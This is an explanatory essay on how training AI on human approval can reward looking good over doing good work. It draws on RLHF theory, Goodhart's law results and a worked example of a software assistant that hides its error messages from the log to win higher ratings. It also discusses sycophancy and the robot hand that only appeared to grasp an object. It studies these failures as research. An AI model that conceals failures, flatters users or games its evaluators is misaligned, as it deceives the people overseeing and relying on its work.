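# Over-optimising for human approval when the evaluator cannot see all of the work

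## How approval becomes the target of training

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. People compare a system's outputs and choose the ones they prefer, and training makes that kind of output more common. This works well when people can see what they are judging, but when they can't, a system can get better at winning approval while its work stays the same or gets worse. One of the earliest documented cases involved a simulated robot hand.

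In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a robot hand to grasp an object using human judgments rather than a formula for grasping. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the hand's controller learned from their picks. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the controller learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, recounts that the evaluators had a single camera view. A flat picture carries little information about depth, so from that angle a hand hovering in front of an object looks much like a hand holding it. The researchers addressed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

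DeepMind (2020) later wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". That describes the result fairly, but the agent need not have intended to fool anyone. Evaluators preferred clips with the hand in front of the object, so training produced more of them. OpenAI described the case in a few sentences and an animation, without counting how often it happened, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how common it is.

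### From comparisons to a trained policy

Human approval can become the target of training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that later work builds on. It starts from the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither demonstrate nor define. In its best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

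The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns situations or prompts into actions or answers. RLHF improves the policy in a loop of three steps.

1. The policy produces samples of its behaviour, and a person compares them two at a time. In 2017 the samples were clips of one to two seconds. The person could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.
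2. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every sample a score. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.
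3. The policy learns, by trial and error, to produce samples that the reward model scores highly. People then compare some of the new samples, and the loop continues.

Training uses a reward model because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. The backflipping policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, too much for people to rate in full. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Even so, the comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against roughly $25 for the computing. So for nearly all of its training, the policy is optimised for the reward model's prediction of what a person would think.

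The same loop trains chatbots, with pairs of answers or conversations in place of video clips. Developers commonly reduce the reward by a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, discuss RLHF alongside two other current sources of reward: the judgements of another AI model, and automatic checkers such as tests for computer code. Human approval matters most for work that no program can mark, such as open-ended advice.

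The training signal may come from annotator feedback, given by people whom a company pays to rate outputs, or from user feedback, given by people using the product. The contractors of 2017 worked from a task description of one or two sentences and answered the average query in three to five seconds. ChatGPT's users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on such feedback. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two models and vote for one. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, adds signals that users give unintentionally, such as asking for the answer again, closing the tab or typing something angry.

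It isn't obvious whether users or annotators make better evaluators. Users know what they wanted, which annotators have to guess. But users often ask because they don't know the answer, and they rate responses casually. A company can give annotators instructions, reference material and time, but annotators paid per item earn more by hurrying, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Either group may reward sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy became conspicuous in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

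### The work, the verdict and the prediction

"Reward" has three meanings here, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol. The true reward is how good the work is by the standard the evaluator would apply with full information. For the robot hand, it is whether the hand is gripping the object. Measuring it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several per item, which is too expensive at scale. Approval is the verdict the evaluator actually gives. The proxy reward is the number that training raises, which in RLHF is normally the reward model's prediction of approval.

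A policy can exploit differences between the reward model's predictions and people's actual judgements. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training and none later. The reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Lambert mentions a similar failure in language models, where policies repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score. Failures like these look bad to anyone who sees them, so people can correct the reward model by marking the behaviour down in new comparisons.

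The robot hand exploited the difference between the evaluators' verdict and the truth. Collecting fresh comparisons does not fix this problem, because the evaluators repeat their mistake and the reward model learns to predict the wrong judgement more accurately. Developers usually discover that a score no longer tracks quality by reading a few outputs themselves, but Wen and colleagues observe that outputs that mislead the evaluators can mislead developers in the same way. Companies also use human ratings to test and advertise their models. If the ratings are wrong in the same direction in training and testing, the test results will show progress even if the model has not improved.

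Wen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading people is harder than misleading a reward model, because training exposes the policy to the reward model's scores and not to people. A trick has to work on the reward model first and then also work on people. It may well do so, since the reward model learned from human choices and can pick up human weaknesses from them, but this needs to be tested.

Much of the quantitative work concerns the more visible failure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can push a reward model before the quality of its answers drops. They distinguished this from cases where the labels themselves fail to match what people want, such as the robot hand, and listed the omission of those cases as the main limitation of their study.

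### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law applies to training on human approval. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. Gao and colleagues trace the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Approval, like other measures, can follow quality closely when nobody is selecting outputs for it. Selecting for approval then favours anything that raises it, including things unrelated to quality. Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is too rare to learn from, so developers commonly reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring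 agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

Over-optimisation means continuing to train a policy after increases in proxy reward have stopped increasing true reward. How soon a policy reaches that point depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes it towards high-scoring outputs. Some definitions are narrower. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the term only for cases where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, although they also describe performance as levelling off or degrading.

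Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, using the same measure. An over-optimised policy has really improved on the measure, but the measure itself is wrong. Testing on new examples, the usual check for overfitting, will therefore miss over-optimisation if the same evaluators or the same reward model score the test.

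Lambert also calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward comes from a learned model and such a model is never exactly right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, more cautiously says that when a proxy rises, what it stands for can improve, stagnate or decline, depending on the data, the objective and the test. The cautious view is better for judging a particular training run. An imperfect proxy is a reason to look for the point where what it stands for starts to decline, but the run may have stopped well before then.

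Past that point, approval can rise while the quality of the work stalls or falls. Wen and colleagues reported a stall, in which people accepted their models' answers more often after RLHF, though the answers were barely more correct than before. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall, in which simulated shoppers grew steadily more satisfied with a chatbot whose advice served them worse and worse. Approval ratings go up in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate measurement of the true reward. After a stall, users get work about as good as before and have more confidence in it than is warranted, whereas after a fall they would have been better off with the system as it was before the training.

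### How work escapes the evaluator

Work can stay out of the evaluator's sight for four different reasons, and a repair for one may do little for another.

Evaluators cannot see some of the steps or states they are judging. Lang and colleagues model this condition formally, calling it partial observability. In their example, an assistant installing software hits an error in each of two runs. It leaves the error message in the log in one run and redirects it to a place where the user will not see it in the other. The user who sees the clean log has to guess what happened, and if the guess is optimistic, the user will prefer the run with the hidden error. Similarly, people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read. A less noticed example comes from the 2017 experiments, in which Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty on large torques, the twisting forces at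 a robot's joints, from simulated robotics tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That was sensible in a simulation, but on a real robot, people judging video clips could not take wear on the joints into account.

An evaluator may also have all of the work on the screen but too little time to examine it. Casper and colleagues remark that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability. A few seconds are enough to judge a two-second clip of a robot, but not a long document or a program. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read, and ten minutes to judge a program. Both limits are longer than the minute or so that they suggest an anonymous internet user might spend. In a pilot study, their evaluators ran an average of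 2.4 simple tests on each program and avoided complicated inputs, so a program that handles easy inputs but fails on hard ones would get through.

A policy does not always learn to game evaluators who are rushed or cannot see all of the work. The agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. If evaluators' errors are random, the policy mostly just learns less. The dangerous errors are those that consistently favour behaviour the policy can learn.

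Extra time is little help to an evaluator who lacks the expertise to recognise a mistake. Casper and colleagues class hurried judgement and partial views as tractable problems, meaning that better-run RLHF could address them, but they class the inability to judge difficult work as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would have to come from outside RLHF. An evaluator who cannot check the substance of the work has to rely on signs of quality, such as a confident tone, which a policy can produce even when the work is poor. Models trained with RLHF can sound sure of themselves when they are wrong, and people may rate them higher for it.

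Finally, people may rate the work before its consequences are known. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, a simulated customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three televisions on offer had it, but neither did. A customer who believes this gives a good rating and discovers the error only after the purchase. The rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to go, and the chatbot's claims shape that expectation, so training on such ratings rewards raising people's hopes. The customer also could not see the product data, so this example mixes two problems. Career advice shows the problem of delay more clearly. A client could read every step of the reasoning, with plenty of time and an expert's help, and still not know for years whether the advice was good.

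## Theory of why a rising score can stop tracking the work

Training on approval can improve the quality of the work, leave it unchanged or reduce it, and several mathematical results show when each happens. Most are calculations of how the quality of the work changes as training optimises harder for a fixed scoring rule.

### What training on a score makes more common

RLHF with a KL penalty rewards a policy for scoring highly and penalises it for moving away from the starting policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) builds its analysis on the policy that best balances the two. Its probability for each answer is the starting policy's probability multiplied by exp(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the developer weakens the KL penalty. If one answer scores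 a point more than another, the odds between them shift in its favour by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 5.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any trait that one can measure in an answer. Call the trait g, and let it be 1 if the answer flatters the user, for instance, and 0 if it does not. Training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the starting policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the same answers. The proof is short. The trained policy's average of g is the starting policy's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z, and subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance over Z. Since Z is always positive, a trait spreads exactly when it covaries positively with the weight exp(βr). It makes no difference whether the trait caused the high scores or whether anyone wanted it.

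When the pressure is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is close to β times the covariance between the trait and the score itself. If an answer either has the trait or lacks it, the trait becomes more common when the starting policy's answers with it score higher on average than those without it. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in averages the mean gap.

Average scores can mislead under strong optimisation pressure, because exp(βr) gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose that answers agreeing with a user's mistake always score 1, while answers correcting it score 0 in 95% of cases and 2 in the other 5%. Corrections average only 0.1, so training with a small β makes agreement more common. But once β passes about 2.9, the few high-scoring corrections carry enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. Similarly, a few extremely high-scoring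 flattering answers can make flattery more common under strong pressure, even if it scores lower on average. A developer who compares average scores can therefore predict only which way training will move at first.

### A policy with three outcomes

An invented example shows over-optimisation from start to finish. Suppose the starting policy does correct work 60% of the time, fails visibly 35% of the time, and fails undetectably 5% of the time. Correct work scores 1 and a visible failure scores 0. An undetected failure scores 1.2, perhaps because a wrong answer without caveats reads better than a right answer with them. The true value is 1 for correct work and 0 for any failure. Multiplying each probability by exp(βr) and rescaling so that they sum to 1 gives these results.

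| Pressure β | Correct work | Visible failure | Disguised failure | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 85% | 2% | 13% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 62% | under 1% | 38% | 1.08 |
| 20 | 18% | under 1% | 82% | 1.16 |

At first, training mostly replaces visible failures with both correct work and disguised failures, so the policy improves. But by β = 3, few visible failures remain, and the mean score can rise much further only if disguised failures replace correct work.

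The turning point follows from a lemma that Shapira and colleagues use in a proof. As β increases, the rate at which a trait becomes more common equals its covariance with the score under the current policy. An outcome with a fixed score therefore becomes more common only while that score is above the policy's current average. Correct work scores 1, so it is most common when the average reaches 1, at β of about 2.96. The average score keeps rising throughout, so tracking it would not show when correct work starts to decline.

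It helps only modestly if the starting policy rarely produces the disguised failure. In this example, disguised failures start at one in twenty and overtake correct work at β of about 12. If they had started at one in a million, they would still have overtaken it at about 67, so making them 50,000 times rarer raises the β at which this happens only about five times. However, the formula assumes perfect optimisation. Real training learns from a limited number of samples and may never come across a failure that rare.

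If a disguised failure instead scores exactly 1, the same as correct work, training favours neither, and their original ratio of twelve to one never changes. Correct work levels off at about 92% and disguised failures at about 8%, however strongly training optimises for the score. If disguised failures scored slightly less than 1, they would slowly disappear. Hiding failures is therefore enough to stall progress, but the work gets worse only if disguised failures have some advantage over correct work. They can look better, as in the table, or take less effort to produce.

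The same thing can happen without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this makes a trait more common if the trait is positively correlated with q^(N − 1), where q is the share of answers that score no higher than the given answer. If disguised failures score 1.2, best-of-N returns one whenever the sample contains one. The share of returned answers that are correct rises from 60% at N = 1 to a peak of 81% at N = 3, then falls to 44% at N = 16 and 8% at N = 50.

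### From biased comparisons to a biased score

The example assumes that disguised failures score higher. In RLHF, that advantage has to come from people's choices, and Shapira and colleagues trace how it gets into the reward model.

Inverting the formula that turns a difference between two scores into a preference probability p gives the score difference as ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of people's preferences over all pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They prove that this average has the same sign as the mean gap in the learned score if the preferences fit the formula and the reward model has unlimited data. Under these conditions, the two are also equal.

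The bias depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction, which can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative, because a 1% win rate corresponds to a very large score difference under the formula. Weak training would then make agreement rarer. If people's preferences don't fit the formula at all, the bias is certain to carry over only when it is large compared with the reward model's errors.

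People may favour responses that agree with a misconception because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts should produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent annotators. They did not test this.

They tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the system's first answer. For each question, they generated 128 answers with the same model, instructing it to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On about 30–40% of the questions, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.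 This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score and applied best-of-N to another model's answers. Increasing N produced more agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less where correction did. This second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

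The sorting test is good evidence for the theory because the tilt measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's. The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. And on most prompts, correction scored higher. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but they did not test it in training.

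### When the score leaves something out

Optimisation can also favour a disguised failure because it takes fewer resources than real work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where the world has several attributes. A person is always better off with more of any attribute, but limited resources restrict how much of everything is possible at once. A system then optimises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

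Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If any resources were still supporting an omitted attribute, the system could move them to a counted one and raise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement first improves the balance between the four, and with all of them at 5 the total would be 20. But the proxy can still rise beyond that point. If no attribute can go below zero, optimisation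 ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then about 14, less than at the start. They found that every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually led to a loss.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which such losses are unlimited. First, for any level of value, however low, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This is typically because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue, for example, adds less value for the resources it uses, and eventually almost none. The precise version also requires that total value and total resource use are each sums over the attributes, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute further never fall close to zero. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far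 enough to cause such a loss. When both conditions hold, changing to another incomplete proxy or optimisation algorithm does not avoid the loss. If the omitted attribute cannot fall very far, the harm is also limited.

The theorem in Kwa and Thomas's forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) concerns what happens once no unused resources remain. A reader commenting on the post objected that the model rules out efficiency gains by assumption, since somebody who moves from sleeping on the floor to sleeping in a bed is better off without giving anything up. This objection is slightly overstated, because the model allows the world to start with unused resources, but it is a good warning against applying the theorem to early training, when a policy may have plenty of plain mistakes to correct. For a chatbot, the scarce resource might be answer length or computing time, and effort used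 to polish a claim is then unavailable for checking it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that every step can be an improvement if a person keeps replacing the proxy with one that counts whatever matters most at the moment, and if the system changes the world slowly and without waste. But the person must see the full state of the world before choosing each new proxy, which an evaluator cannot do when part of the work is hidden.

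*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. The paper represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction through it. Somebody who wants to go north (the true reward) but follows a sign pointing north-east (the proxy) gets further north with every step until they reach a wall that runs slightly south of east. Following the wall still takes them partly in the sign's direction, so they keep going, but they are now moving slightly south. Optimisation changes direction each time it meets another side of the shape, and any of these turns can start the decline. The decline is less likely the closer the proxy's direction is to the true one. In simulations of small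 artificial environments, the true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments.

Economists were already studying the problem of unmeasured work by 1991. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid by results has a reason to neglect those. They also mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test.

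In their model a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. If one task is measured exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The C terms describe how the worker's costs rise with effort, and their ratio gives how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and half a unit lost for each unit added, the bonus rate should be 6. An employer who ignored the unmeasured task would set it at 10. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best rate is usually lower still.

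When only part of a job can be measured, the best bonus for that part is sometimes zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail and that the two kinds of effort are interchangeable for the builder. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the effort away from detail, so a fixed payment is best. Where the work can be divided, they recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones.

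The counterpart in RLHF would be to train less hard on approval when approval misses something important. That advice assumes that the builder works reasonably well for a fixed wage and is willing to follow instructions about how to divide the effort, and this assumption may not carry over to RLHF. Training lightly on approval gives a good result only if the starting policy is already good at the part that nobody measures.

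### Large errors and the KL penalty

The size of the largest judging errors matters too. The score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true value of the work and X is the error. Work selected for a very high U may have a high V, a high X or some of each. The mix depends on how quickly larger values of V and X become rarer, which is described by the tails of their distributions.

If the errors in a score follow a normal distribution, which has a light tail, fewer than 1% of the errors more than four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. Extreme errors are so rare that a very high score is more likely to combine a fairly large error with fairly good work. The probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve in a heavy-tailed distribution, so one enormous error is often the most likely explanation of a very high score. Kwa, Thomas and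 Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both cases for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises the true value without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected work returns to its level before selection.

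The earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, applies this to people rating research plans written by an AI. If the raters' errors were heavy-tailed and the plans' quality was not, choosing the highest-rated plan from an enormous number would be no better than choosing at random.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an extremely high score. Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points on average. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15 nats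 (the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points on average, but its divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were instead e^−t, a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats for either policy.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which would allow the true value to rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, because the policy can then keep raising its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

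Researchers also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of random text and of chatbot text mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched one of the models for high-scoring strings of tokens. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, while diverging from the original model by more than 13 nats of KL divergence. Such a search covers a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out extreme scores elsewhere. A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the score, but a cap can create errors of its own. If the penalty for a trading program's losses is capped, for example, the program has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

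Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under optimisation, although light-tailed errors should make optimisation safer. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality. This dependence makes strong optimisation unsafe in the three-outcome policy. The policy's errors never exceed 1.2, so they have no heavy tail, but the largest error occurs only on failures. If it were equally likely to occur on correct work, the highest score would be 2.2 and would go to correct work, so strong optimisation would be safe.

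Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which a score can stop tracking the work even though judges are right on average. The judges score very good and very bad work exactly, but their scores for middling work vary randomly around the true value. With enough noise, the highest scores go mostly to middling work that got lucky, and pushing harder for a high score stops improving the true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study these outcomes when the score's error and the true value may depend on each other. If both follow a joint normal distribution and the true value varies more than the error, the true value keeps rising with the score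 whatever the correlation between them. In another of their examples, heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the true value is smallest, and selecting for the score drives the true value towards zero, its minimum. In that example, the true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which work tends to have large errors, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

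When errors favour bad work, a KL penalty protects only if the developer sets it at the right strength. The three-outcome policy does its best work about 0.35 nats from the starting policy. At about 2.1 nats, 82% of its work is disguised failures. The developer can measure the divergence and the score at both points, but can't tell from either number which policy does better work.

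## Theory of an evaluator who sees only part of the work

The three-outcome example took its scores as given, whereas Lang and colleagues derive them from what an evaluator can see. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, but almost everything else about RLHF is ideal. The evaluator has stable goals, judges competently and provides as many comparisons as training needs, and training finds the highest-scoring policy.

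### What training learns from a partial view

In the model, a run of work is a sequence of states, such as the successive conditions of a computer while an assistant installs software. Each state has a reward, and the return G of a run is the sum of its rewards. The true value J of a policy is its average return over the runs it produces. The policy has access to every state, but the evaluator sees only an observation of each one, such as a line in a log, so two different runs can produce the same log.

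The evaluator knows that the log is incomplete and forms a belief, B, that assigns a probability to each run that might have produced it. The evaluator values the log at the average return of those runs, weighted by B. If a log could come from a run with a return of 10 or a run with a return of 0, and the evaluator gives the better run an 80% chance, it values the log at 8. The evaluator then chooses between logs using the same formula as in ordinary RLHF.

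Ordinary RLHF treats each choice as a judgement of the run itself. With enough comparisons, the reward model recovers the evaluator's scores up to a constant, but the evaluator gave those scores to the logs. Each run therefore gets the score of its log, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs, and two runs with the same log score the same however much they differ. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's runs, which measures how good the work looks rather than how good it is, as J does. Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferred answers have the same problem because they learn from the same choices.

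### Looking better while doing worse

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's mean overestimation and mean underestimation are the averages of these errors over its runs. In the simplest case, answers are right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the evaluator accepts or rejects them. Mean overestimation is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Dividing it by the share of answers that are wrong gives the false positive rate.

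Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy. They use the policy with the highest true value J as the reference.

- Deceptive inflation means that mean overestimation is higher than under the reference policy, and J_obs is higher too.
- Overjustification means that mean underestimation is lower than under the reference policy, and J is lower too.

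Deceptive inflation follows a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. As with the robot hand, it requires no intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the past week leaves the advisor better informed, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

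Whether a policy counts as deceptive depends on the reference policy it is compared with. In the podcast episode *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Daniel Filan objected that the best possible policy might tell people many things that are hard to explain. A trained policy that told them less could then count as deceptive, even if no realistic training would have produced the better one. Emmons, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team had considered letting readers insert any reference policy, but that the choice changed the meaning of the definition too much.

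They prove in Theorem 4.5 that if ordinary RLHF produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that the best policy does not itself maximise J_obs, which rules out ties.

1. For any run, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because one of the two errors is always zero and the other is the size of the gap.
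2. Averaging over a policy's runs, J_obs − J equals mean overestimation minus mean underestimation.
3. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy, because training maximised J_obs. It has a lower J, because the best policy maximises J. So J_obs − J is larger for the trained policy.
4. By step 2, mean overestimation minus mean underestimation is also larger for the trained policy. Either overestimation rose, or underestimation fell, or both.
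5. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the core of this for AI agents. A worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors favour it by enough to offset its lower true return.

Only step 3 mentions training, and it assumes nothing about RLHF except that J_obs went up. The argument therefore applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, including the same product before and after an update. Emmons similarly suggested to Filan that any process that maximises a person's belief about the outcome faces this trade-off. The sum in step 2 is also useful when approval rises but the quality of the work stays flat. Evaluators may be accepting more bad work, or they may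 have stopped rejecting good work, which would be harmless. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the two kinds of error separately.

The theorem assumes that the trained policy is worse and does not estimate how often this happens or how much is lost. Evaluation errors cause harm when they change which policy looks best, so an overrated policy is not necessarily bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF selects a policy that is overrated but still the best available, and others in which it selects one that is underrated but not the best.

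### When hiding an error pays

The paper's main example is the software assistant that redirects its error messages. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for installing graphics drivers. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics processors. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and the reward is 10 for success and −5 for failure. If the assistant suppresses error messages during the attempt, the reward for failure is −(5 + r), where r is how much the evaluator minds the concealment.

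A successful installation appears in the log either way. But a suppressed failure leaves only the message about the drivers, and so does stopping after the drivers. When evaluators see such a log, they believe with probability p_hide that it conceals a failure. They therefore value it at 1 − p_hide × (5 + r), while a log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5. Suppressing errors raises the score whenever the suspected cost is smaller than the visible one, which means

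p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so RLHF stops rewarding concealment only if evaluators are more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The values below use p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5.

| After installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Mean overestimation | Mean underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
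| Try CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but suppressing them looks one point better to the evaluator. Suppressing them also loses half a point of true value, so the overestimation is 1.5 points.

The true loss is small here because a concealed failure is only slightly worse than a visible one. The loss can be larger when evaluators are more trusting. If they suspect concealment with a probability of only 5%, training favours suppressing errors as long as r is below 95, which allows a concealed failure to be almost 20 times as bad as a visible one. Lang and colleagues also ran the training in simulation with p = 0.5, varying r and p_hide, and the learned policy switched from suppressing errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the calculation for a simulated evaluator who behaves as the model assumes, but not for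 people.

### When suspicion does harm

More suspicion solves the problem in this example only because installing CUDA was worth trying. If p is below 1/3, the expected gain from CUDA is smaller than the expected loss, and the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. Ordinary RLHF then never finds the best policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Trying CUDA with errors suppressed always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a better one.

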